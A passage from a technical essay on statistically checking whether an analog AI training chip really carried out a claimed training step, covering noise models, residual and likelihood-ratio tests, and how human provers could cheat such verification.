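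The pulse log belongs in the claim too. In Gokmen and Vlasov's scheme, every cell in a row receives the same row pulses. If the row sends a pulse with probability 0.8 in each of ten slots, about 11% of its trains have a pulse in every slot, and all the cells in that row can then expect a quarter more steps than usual. Without the log, the verifier would have to treat the cells as linked. With the log, the verifier knows the number of pulses n<sub>ij</sub> on each cell. The simulator draws the cells' responses separately, so the probability of the whole update is a product:

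P( w<sub>1</sub> | w<sub>0</sub>, B, R, θ ) = Π<sub>ij</sub> p( w<sub>1,ij</sub> | w<sub>0,ij</sub>, n<sub>ij</sub>, θ<sub>ij</sub> )

Some training algorithms, such as AGAD, would require the prover to log analog readings as well. According to *Specialized Update Algorithms*, a page in the documentation of IBM's aihwkit, AGAD sends pulses to the main array only if two averages of its analog readings differ by more than noise would explain. Whether a weight changes therefore depends on random readings.

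### Testing a single draw

The verifier sees only one result of the step, but that result contains a separate random draw for every weight. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, use this view to test single images, treating one draw with *d* dimensions as a sequence of *d* draws. To put all the weights on the same scale, the verifier can calculate a residual for each one:

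z = (claimed change − expected change) / predicted standard deviation

Take the molecular memory cell from the first section, where four pulses should raise the conductance by 1,430 nanosiemens, with a scatter of 95. If the claimed change is 1,500, z is 0.74, which is unremarkable. Now suppose that a million such cells should each receive four pulses, and that every change is 1% too large on average. This shifts each z by 0.15, far too little to notice in one cell. But the average of a million independent residuals has a standard deviation of only 0.001, so it would lie about 150 standard deviations from zero. (A noise model that was wrong by 1% would look the same.)

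The amount of scatter is just as predictable. In an honest update, the squares of the residuals average 1, with a standard deviation of √(2/*d*), or 0.0014 for a million weights, so the average almost always falls between 0.995 and 1.005. Honest updates therefore lie in a thin shell around the ideal update, at a distance of about √*d* standard deviations, here 1,000. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) call such a region the typical set in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. The ideal update has the highest probability density, but a real chip would practically never produce it.

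Noise can have the right total scatter without being random. Wang and colleagues construct a false sequence that repeats the same two values forever, chosen so that their squares sum to 2. The squares average 1, so the sequence passes a test of total scatter, but a test for correlations between nearby values easily detects the repetition. An analog update could fail to be random in a similar way, for example if the prover copied the same noise from one column to the next.

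Wang and colleagues also note that nobody had made typicality work for single samples from general distributions. One difficulty is that image models have to estimate their distribution from examples. The verifier of an analog step starts with an easier problem because the noise model specifies each cell's distribution, although the calculation is only as accurate as that model.

### Known cells and known populations

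The meaning of the device parameters θ depends on the null hypothesis. Under a known-cell null, the verifier has values for every cell on the prover's chip. Under a population null, the verifier knows only how such values vary across chips of this type, which is what a preset provides.

Two cells are enough to show the difference. In IBM's default settings for its constant-step device, the step size varies by 30% between cells and by another 30% between pulses on the same cell. Suppose cell A takes steps 1.3 times the average size, cell B takes steps 0.7 times the average, and a batch sends each 100 upward pulses. Measured in average steps, A should move by 130 with a standard deviation of 3.9, and B by 70 with a standard deviation of 2.1. A verifier who knows only the population statistics expects each cell to move by 100, with a standard deviation of about 30. The table shows the verdicts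 at a 5% false-alarm rate, ignoring read noise.

| Claimed change, A and B | Residuals with known cells | Verdict | Residuals with known population | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131 and 69 | 0.3 and −0.5 | Accept | 1.0 and −1.0 | Accept |
| 100 and 100 | −7.7 and 14.3 | Reject | 0 and 0 | Accept |
| 69 and 131 | −15.6 and 29.0 | Reject | −1.0 and 1.0 | Accept |
| 131 and 200 | 0.3 and 61.9 | Reject | 1.0 and 3.3 | Reject |

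The population null accepts the two results when they are swapped, even though this chip would essentially never produce them that way. The pair 100 and 100 also fits this null better than the honest result does. Its acceptance region covers about 110 times the area of the known-cell region, and each further pair of cells like these multiplies the ratio by another 110.

Across many chips, both verifiers would reject about 5% of honest updates, so the false-alarm rate does not show which one has the better test. The same problem arises in weather forecasting. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) compares a forecast based only on long-term averages with an ideal one that uses all of today's data. It treats the two as equally well calibrated, meaning that outcomes occur as often as predicted, and attributes the difference in precision entirely to the information behind them. *Distributional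 Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a forecast with a very wide range can be perfectly calibrated and nearly useless.

In a simulation, the cell values are easy to obtain because aihwkit's source code includes a function that returns a tile's hidden parameters. On a real chip, the experimenter has to estimate them with test pulses. With the 30% variation between pulses used above, 100 test pulses would give a cell's step size to within about 3%. That error is as large as the random scatter of the update, and the two combine to 4.2%. With 900 test pulses, the total falls to 3.2%, but the extra pulses also age the cell. A practical test would therefore fall between the two nulls, much closer to the known-cell one.

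The measurements have to be separate from the update under test. If cell A moves by 69 after 100 pulses, a step size of 0.69 fits the result exactly. A verifier who fitted each cell's step size to the claimed update would accept any update whose changes had the right signs.

### The argument for replacing exact recomputation

The case for accepting a statistical check in place of exact re-execution rests on four premises:

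1. The prover fixed the checkpoint, the data, the training rule and the source of the pulse trains before the update existed, and both sides had already agreed on the test.
2. The noise model correctly describes the prover's chip.
3. The test would probably reject the deviations that matter.
4. Someone independent of the prover vouches for the noise model.

If all four hold, a passing update is good evidence that the prover carried out the claimed step, at least in the respects the test can detect.

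The check is much weaker if the prover can choose the inputs after the update. A cell that moved by six steps when it should have received four pulses looks suspicious, unless the prover can still edit the log to show six pulses. The prover could similarly choose the data or the random seed behind the pulse trains to fit the result. The check is more vulnerable to this than exact re-execution, because its tolerance for noise makes it easier to find other inputs that fit.

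Publishing a digital fingerprint of the inputs beforehand would help, but the timing needs proof. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) describes a protocol for chains of language-model calls whose results vary between runs. The party that runs a step publishes fingerprints of the inputs, the output and the rules for comparing results. But these become public together, after the step has finished, so the protocol relies on the assumption that the party chose the rules before seeing the output. Otherwise, a dishonest party could look at the output and then choose rules that it would satisfy.

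An incorrect noise model can cause the check to reject honest provers or accept false claims. According to the documentation for IBM's aihwkit, simulating the physics in great detail is not feasible for large networks, so the kit represents only the combined effects of noise in the forward and backward passes. Rasch and colleagues report a slight mismatch between their model of phase-change memory and measurements in the first 1,000 seconds after programming, because real cells start to drift at different times. Le Gallo and colleagues leave it to users to decide whether the kit's treatment of slow effects such as diffusion is reasonable for their hardware. A chip designer can make that judgement alone, but a verifier and a prover with opposing interests would have to agree on it.

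A test with the right inputs and the right noise model can still accept false results if its threshold is too loose. In Alimoğlu's experiments, a check with a single fixed threshold accepted 44 of 45 honest repetitions and rejected 104 of 105 answers to unrelated questions. But when the dishonest party made up a false answer to the right question, the check passed it in 27 of 29 trials. Running the step five times instead of once did not help, because repetition measured the distance more precisely without making the threshold stricter. A threshold based on how much each step's own repetitions varied caught 19 of the 29. The fixed threshold had to allow for the noisiest step, so it was too loose for the others, much as a population null is too loose for a particular cell. The samples were small and the experiments compared texts, so the detection rates do not carry over to analog chips.

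The last premise is that the verifier has good reason to trust the noise model. If the model comes only from the prover, the verifier has no good reason to rely on it, even if it is correct. The prover has the chip and is best placed to measure it, but also benefits from every increase in the stated noise. Without independent confirmation, a pass shows only that the update agrees with the prover's description of the hardware.

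A verifier can check training on a deterministic digital chip by re-running it exactly, without a noise model, but checking an analog chip relies partly on measurements and the people who make them.

### Four difficult cases

Suppose a prover calculates the ideal update on a digital computer and submits it unchanged. A verifier who rejects only updates that lie too far from the ideal will give it a perfect score. But a verifier who also sets a lower limit on scatter will reject it, because with a million weights, an average squared residual of zero is about 700 standard deviations below the expected value of 1. Nalisnick and colleagues mention a similar case, in which an image model assigned an all-black picture the highest density of any input tested but was never observed to generate one.

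Karvonen and colleagues chose not to penalise results that match too closely, because their range of honest results covered several types of GPU and a provider should not fail for happening to use the same equipment as the verifier. This reasoning doesn't apply to an analog chip with known noise, because an honest prover following the claimed training rule could not produce zero scatter. A more moderate shortfall is ambiguous. If the average squared residual is 0.25, the prover may have used different hardware or checked and corrected each write, or the noise model may overstate the standard deviation by a factor of two. If the check is only meant to confirm that the prover used the declared data, there is little reason to object to an unusually accurate update.

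In a harder case, the prover runs the verifier's simulator on a GPU and submits one of its results. The update then comes from exactly the stated distribution, so no test on the weights can reject it more often than it would an honest update. This would not take much compute. Rasch and colleagues report that simulated analog training often takes only two to five times as long as digital training. In their example, one pass through the training data took 60 seconds instead of 15.

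Knowing the individual cells limits this somewhat. A simulator that draws new cells from a preset will pass under the population null but fail under the known-cell null, because its cells have the wrong step sizes. A known-cell pass therefore shows that whoever made the update had either the chip or detailed measurements of it, and the prover would normally have both.

An honest prover can also fail because of a few faulty cells if the noise model assumes that every cell works, as the resistive-array presets do by default. IBM's kit models a faulty cell as one stuck at a fixed value. In the example with a million molecular cells, a stuck cell that should have moved by 1,430 nanosiemens has a residual of −15, which adds about 225 to the sum of squares. Nineteen such cells push the total more than three standard deviations above its expected value.

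Rejecting this update is correct in one sense, because the weights did not come from the stated distribution, but it does not show that the prover cheated. The false-alarm rate does not cover this case, since it applies only to chips that behave as the model describes. If the faults existed at calibration, a known-cell model would include them and the update would pass. For faults that appear later, the verifier needs a way to retest the chip before drawing conclusions about the prover.

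Finally, a prover could run the step many times and keep the result with some preferred property, such as a slightly better score on a chosen set of questions. The prover performs every run honestly, but the selected result is no longer a random draw. If the property varies roughly normally between runs, the best of 1,000 results is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting along one direction like this adds only about 10 to the sum of squares, which typically varies by about 1,400 for a million weights. The verifier would therefore miss the selection unless it tested for that property.

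Repeated attempts on the chip leave some trace, because rewriting the starting weights adds errors that the noise model for a single step does not include. Generating the candidates in a simulator avoids these errors.

### Consistency and proof of origin

The simulated update and the selected one both pass because the check only compares the weights with a distribution. It cannot detect where the prover calculated them or how many attempts the prover discarded. Alimoğlu distinguishes such consistency with a claim from "execution provenance", which means that the claimed process actually produced the result. Karvonen and colleagues make a related distinction for records of a language model's internal activity. A provider can write any text, run it through the model and obtain a perfect record, which proves that the model could process the text but not that the model generated it.

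Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence for consistency:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | claim true) / P(pass | claim false)

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a true claim passes 99% of the time. If the only realistic alternative is a deviation that the test detects 90% of the time, a false claim passes 10% of the time, and a pass multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 9.9. If the alternative is a draw from an accurate simulator, a false claim also passes 99% of the time, and a pass leaves the odds unchanged. How much a pass supports the claim therefore depends on which alternatives the verifier considers realistic. A false-alarm rate of 1% does not mean that a claim that passes is 99% likely to be true.

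The education start-up described earlier may care mostly about consistency. If the weights look like the result of training on the right data under the right rule, the start-up loses little if the provider simulated the chip. Simulation is a bigger problem under an agreement that limits how states use their hardware, because a prover who simulates the declared work on a GPU leaves the declared analog chips free for something else. Proving that the weights came from the chip would require evidence from outside the weights, such as a secure device that signs a record of each step the chip performs. To rule out selection, that record would also have to include the attempts the prover discarded.

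## How much a test can detect when the noise model is right

Even with a perfect noise model and full knowledge of every cell, a verifier can't distinguish a small enough deviation from noise. The smallest detectable deviation depends on the number of weights and, even more, on whether the verifier knows what kind of deviation to look for. The numbers below are illustrative calculations, since nobody has published such measurements from a chip.

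The false-alarm rate applies only to honest updates. Power, the probability that the test rejects a false update, depends on the deviation. Suppose the verifier computes a single standardized residual z and rejects the update whenever z exceeds 3.09. An honest update then fails 0.1% of the time. An update whose deviation shifts z by 1 fails only about 2% of the time, and one whose deviation shifts it by 3.09 fails half the time. A power of 99% requires a shift of 3.09 + 2.33 = 5.42.

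Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, compare the balance between false alarms and missed detections to the old question of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner. The answer depends on the punishment and on the danger of letting a guilty person go. They argue that mathematics can show how to control both risks, but the investigator has to decide how to balance them. An unfounded accusation between states could do great harm, so the examples here use a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for one step and a power of 99%.

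### A test for any misfit

The simplest general test adds up the squared residuals of all *d* weights:

S = Σ<sub>i</sub> z<sub>i</sub>²

For an honest update with normally distributed noise, S averages *d* with a standard deviation of √(2*d*), or about 1,400 for a million weights. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the verifier rejects when S exceeds about 1,004,400.

Suppose a deviation shifts the residual of weight *i* by h<sub>i</sub>. On average, S then rises by the sum of the squared shifts, which equals *d*·r², where r is the root-mean-square shift per weight. To reach 99% power, this rise has to be about 5.42 standard deviations:

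*d*·r² ≈ 5.42 · √(2*d*), so r ≈ 2.77 / *d*<sup>1/4</sup>

For a million weights, r is about 0.088 standard deviations of the noise, after a small correction because the deviation also makes S more variable. The molecular memory cells discussed earlier have a scatter of 95 nanosiemens over four pulses, so for them r is about 8 nanosiemens, or 0.6% of the intended change.

The test result does not depend on where the deviation lies. Shifting every weight by 0.088 adds about 7,700 to the sum, and so does shifting a single weight by 88.

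### A test for one named deviation

A verifier who suspects a specific deviation can do much better. Let p<sub>0</sub> be the probability density of a result if the claim is true, and p<sub>1</sub> its density if the prover made that deviation. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the most powerful test with a given false-alarm rate rejects the results for which the likelihood ratio, p<sub>1</sub>/p<sub>0</sub>, exceeds some cut-off.

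The proof compares this likelihood-ratio test with any other test that has the same false-alarm rate. Because the rates are equal, the results that only the likelihood-ratio test rejects have the same total probability under the claim as the results that only the other test rejects. The ratios in the first group are all above the cut-off, and those in the second are all at or below it. If the deviation is real, the first group is therefore at least as probable as the second, so the other test cannot have more power.

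For independent normal residuals, the logarithm of the ratio is

log(p<sub>1</sub>/p<sub>0</sub>) = Σ<sub>i</sub> (h<sub>i</sub>z<sub>i</sub> − h<sub>i</sub>²/2)

The second term doesn't depend on the result. The best test therefore multiplies each residual by the shift that the deviation would cause there, and adds up the products:

T = Σ<sub>i</sub> h<sub>i</sub>z<sub>i</sub> / √(Σ<sub>i</sub> h<sub>i</sub>²)

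For an honest update, T is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Under the deviation, its mean rises to √(Σh<sub>i</sub>²), which equals r·√*d*. As with the single residual, 99% power requires a shift of 5.42, so

r = 5.42 / √*d*

With a million weights, r is 0.0054, about a sixteenth of the value the general test requires. For the molecular cells, that value of r corresponds to half a nanosiemens, or 0.04% of the intended change.

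The directed test is so much more sensitive because it adds the residuals before squaring. A million small shifts in the expected pattern add up in full, while the random errors mostly cancel. The general test squares each residual first, which makes a small shift even smaller and discards its sign.

| Number of weights | Detectable shift, any misfit | Detectable shift, named deviation |
|---|---|---|
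| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.054 |
| 1 million | 0.088 | 0.0054 |
| 100 million | 0.028 | 0.00054 |

The shifts are given per weight, in standard deviations of the noise. Having 100 times as many weights makes the directed test ten times as sensitive, but the general test only about three times as sensitive.

The verifier needs to know the pattern of the deviation but not its size. In one of Neyman and Pearson's examples, the best test for an increase in the mean of a normal distribution is the same for any size of increase. One test can therefore cover every increase in the learning rate. A decrease needs its own test, because no single test is best in both directions.

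Another example concerns the standard deviation of a normal distribution with a known mean. The best test for a uniform excess of noise rejects any result outside a sphere around the expected one, which is the same as rejecting when the sum of squares is too large. With a million weights, this test can detect noise that is 0.4% too large, but it is weak against small shifts.

The same example shows that ignoring known information weakens a test. With five observations and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best test misses a doubled standard deviation 42% of the time. A test that measures scatter around the sample's own average instead of the known mean misses it 49% of the time. A verifier likewise loses power if it ignores the expected changes that the simulator provides.

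### Choosing which deviations to look for

A directed test loses power when the actual shifts don't match the expected pattern. If their correlation with that pattern is ρ, the test responds only to r·ρ. It still does better than the sum-of-squares test as long as ρ is above about 0.06, so a rough guess at the deviation can be enough. But two unrelated patterns over a million weights typically have a correlation of about 0.001, so a guess unrelated to the actual shifts leaves the test with almost no power.

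Running many directed tests reduces sensitivity only slightly. A verifier testing for 1,000 possible deviations can set each test's false-alarm rate to one in a million, which keeps the total rate at or below 0.1%. The threshold for each test rises from 3.09 to 4.75, but the detectable shift rises only from 0.0054 to 0.0071.

Physicists who search collider data for unknown particles face a similar choice. *Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing* (Grosso, Letizia and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with 50 data points from a mixture of two normal distributions, tested against a standard normal distribution. The researchers find which of a family of alternative distributions best fits the data and calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing at least as much evidence against the standard normal distribution if the data had come from it.

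When the family contained only single normal distributions, the p-value was 0.68, and the test missed the difference. With mixtures of two normals, the p-value fell to 0.05. With mixtures of 15, the test failed again, because such a flexible alternative can fit the random bumps in any dataset, including one produced honestly. A verifier could make the same mistake by fitting a very flexible "deviation" to a single update.

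### When most cells receive no pulse

Normal noise is a reasonable approximation when every cell receives several pulses, but many training updates are much smaller than that. Le Gallo and colleagues explain that when an update is smaller than the change from one pulse, the toolkit sends a pulse with a probability below one. In Gokmen and Vlasov's simulations, the learning rate started at 0.01 and one pulse typically changed a weight by 0.001. At that learning rate, a cell whose product of input and error is 0.001 receives 0.01 pulses on average, so about 99 in 100 such cells don't change.

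Consider a million cells that each expect 0.01 pulses in a known direction. They share the same average step, and their cycle-to-cycle variation is that of IBM's ReRamArrayOM preset, 0.4158 steps per pulse. The verifier has no pulse log, and the example leaves out write noise and read noise. The number of pulses on a cell roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events. With λ for the expected number of pulses and σ for the cycle-to-cycle variation, the change in each cell, measured in steps, has

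mean = λ = 0.01

variance = λ(1 + σ²) = 0.0117

The standard deviation is 0.108 steps, about eleven times the mean. A cell without a pulse has a residual of −0.09. A cell that receives one average pulse has a residual of 9.1, and its square is 84. The 10,000 or so cells that receive pulses therefore supply about 99% of the sum of squares, and their number varies from run to run. The variance of a squared residual is

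2 + λ(1 + 6σ² + 3σ⁴) / [λ(1 + σ²)]² ≈ 157

compared with 2 for normal noise. Over a million weights, the standard deviation of S rises from about 1,400 to about 12,500.

These heavy tails can hide a serious deviation. Suppose the prover used the wrong batch, which pushed half the cells the wrong way but kept the expected number of pulses the same. S would rise by about 17,000 on average. With normal noise, that rise would be 12 standard deviations, and the test would almost certainly detect it. With rare pulses, it is only 1.4 standard deviations, and the general test catches the wrong batch about 4% of the time.

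A directed test easily detects an update computed from the wrong batch. The verifier multiplies each change by its expected direction (+1 or −1) and adds the results. For an honest update, the total has a mean of 10,000 steps and a standard deviation of 108. For an update from the wrong batch, the total is near zero, 92 standard deviations below that mean.

If the prover increased every expected change by the same proportion, for example by raising the learning rate, the directed test would reliably detect an increase of 5.9% or more. The likelihood-ratio test lowers this limit to 5.5%. In this model a cell moves only if it receives a pulse, so the test can count the cells that moved and ignore the random size of each step, though the count still varies by about 1%. Under these assumptions, even the best test of a single training step will often miss an increase below about 6% of the average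 update.

For the test that sums the changes, the limit is approximately

5.42 · √((1 + σ²) / (λ*d*))

The product λ*d* is the total number of pulses the verifier expects. With 100 million weights instead of one million, the limit falls from 5.9% to 0.59%. Fewer pulses per weight raise the limit, so a very small learning rate makes each step harder to check.

The sum of squares does almost as well as the directed test here, with a limit of about 7%. This is because a higher learning rate sends more pulses, and every extra pulse adds to the scatter. The sum of squares missed the wrong batch because that error didn't change the number of pulses.

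#### Shared pulses, logs and read noise

The calculation treats the cells as independent, but cells in the same row or column share a pulse train. For a single training example on a 1,000 × 1,000 array with ten time slots, the same 10,000 expected coincidences come from only about 316 row pulses and 316 column pulses. The total number of coincidences then varies by about 8% instead of 1%, and the smallest detectable increase in the learning rate is roughly 50%. Spreading the update over many training examples reduces the problem because each example uses new pulse trains.

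A pulse log removes the uncertainty about which pulses were sent, so only the cycle-to-cycle variation remains. The standard deviation of the total falls to 42 steps, and the verifier can detect from the sum that the cells responded 2.3% too strongly to the logged pulses. If the log also includes the random seed, the verifier can recompute the pulses exactly from the inputs and errors, so even a tiny change in the learning rate can show up as a mismatch between the recomputed and logged pulses.

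Designers may accept much noisier cells than a verifier would like. Gokmen and Vlasov found that training lost little accuracy until cycle-to-cycle variation exceeded 150% of the average step. At that level, the detection limit rises from 2.3% to 8.1%.

Noise in real readings would weaken all these tests. *Training large-scale ANNs on simulated resistive crossbar arrays* (2019) warns that a single noisy reading may not distinguish neighbouring states. Read noise affects every cell, including the 99% that received no pulse. If each reading had an error of 0.14 steps, as in the molecular cells at a mid-range conductance, the limit for summing the changes without a log would rise from 5.9% to 12%. The likelihood-ratio test would recover much of this loss because it gives little weight to cells that barely moved.

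### Wrong batches, replaced examples and learning rates

The detection limits are in units of noise, but a verifier wants to know what the prover could have changed. The ratio u, the typical size of the intended update divided by the noise, connects the two. It is about 15 for the molecular cells with four pulses and about 0.09 in the example with rare pulses.

Changing the learning rate by a fraction ε shifts the residuals by ε·u. Replacing training examples has an effect that depends on how similar their gradients are. In the simplest case, all the gradients have the same size and no correlation with each other. Their squares then add, so a batch of *n* examples has a squared gradient proportional to *n*. Replacing *k* of them removes *k* contributions and adds *k* new ones, which gives a squared difference proportional to 2*k*. The shift is therefore

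r = u · √(2*k*/*n*)

The table gives the smallest u at which each test reaches 99% power, for a batch of 256 examples, a million weights and normal noise.

| Deviation | Smallest u, sum of squares | Smallest u, directed test |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 examples replaced | 0.062 | 0.0038 |
| 10 examples replaced | 0.31 | 0.019 |
| 1 example replaced | 0.99 | 0.061 |
| Learning rate changed by 10% | 0.88 | 0.054 |
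| Learning rate changed by 1% | 8.8 | 0.54 |

At a u of 15, even the general test would detect every deviation in the table. At a u of 0.09, the directed test would detect all but the last, while the general test would detect only the wrong batch, and would miss that too if the pulses are rare.

The directed column assumes that the verifier knows which data the prover used instead. An outsider usually won't know this, but can still test whether the declared data affected the update. To test the whole batch, the outsider multiplies each residual by the corresponding expected change, adds the products, and checks that the total is as large as it should be. If the actual batch has nothing in common with the declared one, the test needs a u of only 0.0054.

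The verifier can also test for each declared example separately. With 256 tests and a combined false-alarm rate of 0.1%, finding one missing example requires a u of 0.11, compared with 0.061 for a verifier who knows the replacement. At a u of 0.09, the test would still detect the missing example about nine times in ten.

Real gradients are often correlated, which makes replacements harder to detect. Swapping one photograph of a cat for a similar one may hardly change the gradient, and then no test of the weights will detect the swap. The swap would also have little effect on that training step, but an agreement that bans particular data might still forbid it.

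### When the simulator gives samples but no formula

The directed test needs each weight's expected change and noise, and the exact likelihood ratio needs the whole probability density. Some simpler device models have usable formulas for these. But when a cell's response changes after every pulse, or the training algorithm passes noisy readings from one array to another, the density may be too complicated to write down. Even then, the verifier can run the simulator many times.

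One can estimate the mean and standard deviation of each weight from these runs and then treat the noise as normal. This needs many runs, because with N runs, errors in the estimates raise the average squared residual of an honest update from 1 to about 1 + 3/N. With 1,000 runs and a million weights, that adds about 3,000 to the sum of squares, which raises the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to about 17%. With 10,000 runs, the rate is about 0.2%.

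More runs don't help if the noise is far from normal. In the example with rare pulses, a threshold based on a standard deviation of 1,400 instead of 12,500 would reject about 36% of honest updates.

#### Kernel tests in high dimensions

A kernel test is a general test of whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. It uses a function called a kernel to score how similar two samples are, typically giving higher scores to samples that lie closer together. The test compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between the sets. For suitable kernels, its statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, approaches zero as the number of samples grows only if the two distributions are identical, so in principle the test can detect any difference.

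High dimensions make small differences hard to find. If each sample is a whole update with a million weights, the squared distance between two honest updates averages 2 million, in noise units, with a standard deviation of about 2,800. The smallest deviation that a directed test can reliably detect adds only 29 to that average, so a kernel based on distance barely changes.

Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, measured this loss in simulations. They compared two normal distributions whose means differed by 1 in a single coordinate, then added coordinates in which the distributions were the same. The kernel test lost power as the dimension grew, for every kernel width they tried. They argue that some earlier experiments had looked more favourable because the distributions also differed in every new coordinate,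 which made the total difference larger.

A verifier could meet both situations. A changed learning rate affects nearly all the weights, so a larger network provides more evidence. Tampering with a few weights is closer to Reddi and colleagues' case, where extra weights add mostly noise. The sum of squares has the same weakness, since the total shift needed for detection grows with the fourth root of the number of weights.

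Later theory is more encouraging in some settings. Gao and Shao (2021) proved in *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* that their version of the test can detect differences in moderately high dimensions. According to *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Yan and Zhang, 2022), which kinds of difference a kernel test can detect depends on how the number of samples compares with the dimension. Both analyses let the number of samples grow with the dimension, but a verifier has only one real update from a given step, even though it can simulate as many as the budget allows.

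The test's power also depends on the width of the kernel, which sets how close two samples must be to count as similar. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance* (2025) reports an experiment on detecting a difference larger than an agreed tolerance, using samples with only two dimensions. The power was 90% at the best of five widths and 4% at the worst. The common rule of setting the width to the median distance between samples gave 33%. But in Reddi and colleagues' experiment with normal distributions, the same rule gave the highest power of all the widths. A verifier would need to use simulated deviations to choose the width before seeing the real update.

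Cui, Li and Song (2025), in *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis*, attribute part of the problem to the standard test adding up squared differences in all directions, including many that it can estimate only poorly. Their version keeps only the leading directions, and it had more power than existing kernel tests in their simulations. It would help a verifier only if the deviation lies mainly in those directions.

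#### Trained classifiers

Another option is to train a classifier to tell two sets of samples apart. If it does no better than guessing on samples it has not seen, it has found no difference. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes the main trade-off. A more flexible classifier can find subtler differences, but it needs more training samples, which leaves fewer for the test.

Accuracy is a crude measure of the result. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) analyses a simple linear classifier on normal distributions with different means. The classifier's sensitivity improves with more data at the best possible rate, but its power always stays somewhat below the optimum. One reason, according to *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016), is that accuracy counts only right and wrong answers, so with 40 samples it can take only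 about 40 values. Accuracy on the training data is worse still, because in high dimensions a classifier can fit even random labels perfectly.

Grosso and colleagues instead train a model to estimate the likelihood ratio and use the estimate as the test statistic. In their comparisons, this was more sensitive than classification accuracy. They were evaluating their own method, mostly on particle physics problems with many data points and a few variables per point.

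A verifier can put an analog update into a similar form by treating each weight as one data point, as the residual tests do. The variables could be the weight's residual, its starting value and the change predicted from the claimed gradient. The predicted change must be included, because without it the classifier could not detect whether the right weights had moved.

The verifier can also simulate both the claimed step and a suspected deviation, and train the classifier to distinguish them. *Likelihood-free hypothesis testing* (2022) studies how to decide which of two simulated distributions real data came from. With enough simulated samples to learn both distributions accurately, the test needs about as much real data as if their formulas were known. It needs far fewer simulations when more real data is available. *Kernel-Based Tests for Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing* (2023) examines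 the same trade-off for kernel tests. Since a single training step gives the verifier a fixed amount of real data, it makes sense to run many simulations.

#### Ranking the real update

A rank test can set the threshold for any statistic without a formula. The verifier calculates the statistic for the real update and for 999 new simulated ones, and rejects the claim if the real update has the highest value of the 1,000. If the claim and the noise model are correct, each update is equally likely to have the highest value, so the false-alarm rate is exactly 0.1% (apart from ties). This holds even with heavy tails and shared pulse trains, if the simulator reproduces them, and with errors in the estimated means, if the verifier fixes the estimates before drawing the 999 updates.

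The ranking controls false alarms but adds no power. A sum of squares that usually misses a wrong batch will still usually miss it after ranking, so the verifier should rank a directed statistic as well. The main drawback is computing time. At the simulation speeds Rasch and colleagues report, 999 simulations of one step would take about as long as 2,000 to 5,000 digital steps.

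## What happens when the noise model is wrong

All the detection limits so far assume a perfect noise model. No published model is perfect, and with a million weights, even a small error in the model can make honest updates fail the check.

Suppose the chip's real noise is 1% larger than the model predicts. Each squared residual averages 1.01², or 1.0201, instead of 1. Over a million weights, the sum of squares rises by about 20,000, which is 14 times its standard deviation of 1,400. A verifier who rejects anything above 1,004,400, the limit for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, would reject practically every honest update. Noise only 0.1% larger than modelled raises the false-alarm rate to about 5%.

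With a million weights, the verifier has a million residuals and can measure their total scatter so precisely that a small error in the noise model looks the same as cheating.

A model that overstates the noise helps a dishonest prover. If it overstates the noise by 1%, the sum for an honest update falls 14 standard deviations below its expected value, so a prover can deviate further before the sum approaches the limit. The smallest shift that the test reliably detects rises from 0.088 to 0.17 standard deviations per weight.

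### The cost of a wider limit

Raising the limit allows for errors in the noise model, but it also lets small shifts in the weights pass. To accept honest updates despite a 5% error in the variance (about 2.5% in the standard deviation), a verifier would reject only sums above 1,054,600. A shift of 0.22 standard deviations in every weight would then pass too, because it also adds about 5% to the sum (0.22² ≈ 0.05). For the molecular memory cells, that shift is 21 nanosiemens, or 1.5% of the intended change.

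| Number of weights | Excess noise at which half of honest updates fail | Detectable shift, exact limit | Detectable shift, 5% allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.2% | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| 1 million | 0.22% | 0.088 | 0.24 |
| 100 million | 0.022% | 0.028 | 0.23 |

A larger network makes the test more sensitive when the limit is exact, but with the allowance, the test cannot detect a shift smaller than 0.22, however many weights the network has.

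If a deviation shifts each weight by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.22, the residuals follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1.05, exactly as they would if the chip were 2.5% noisier than the model. Because the verifier has only one draw from each cell, no test can separate these two explanations unless the verifier knows something about the pattern of the deviation.

### Wrong scatter and wrong averages

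A directed test, which adds up the residuals in a pattern chosen beforehand, still works well when the model gets the size of the noise slightly wrong. If the noise is 1% larger than modelled, the standard deviation of the total rises from 1 to 1.01, and the false-alarm rate rises only from 0.10% to 0.11%. If the noise is 20% larger than modelled, the false-alarm rate rises to 0.5%.

The check is vulnerable to errors in the noise model's average step size. In the molecular cells, a four-pulse update is about 15 times the noise. If every cell takes steps 1% larger than the model predicts, each residual shifts by 0.15 times the noise, and the result of a test for a higher learning rate shifts by 150 standard deviations. To keep this error below one standard deviation, the verifier would have to know the average step to within 0.007%. The final weights can't distinguish a 1% larger step from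 a 1% higher learning rate either, because both change the weights in the same way.

Errors that differ from cell to cell do much less harm to this test. If the model's step size is about 1% too large for some cells and 1% too small for others, at random, the errors mostly cancel in the total, though not in the sum of squares.

| Error in the noise model | Sum of squares | Test for a higher learning rate |
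|---|---|---|
| Noise is 1% larger than modelled | Rises by 14 standard deviations | Spreads 1% wider |
| Each cell's step is off by about 1%, independently | Rises by 16 | Spreads 1% wider |
| Every cell's step is 1% larger than modelled | Rises by 16 | Rises by 150 |

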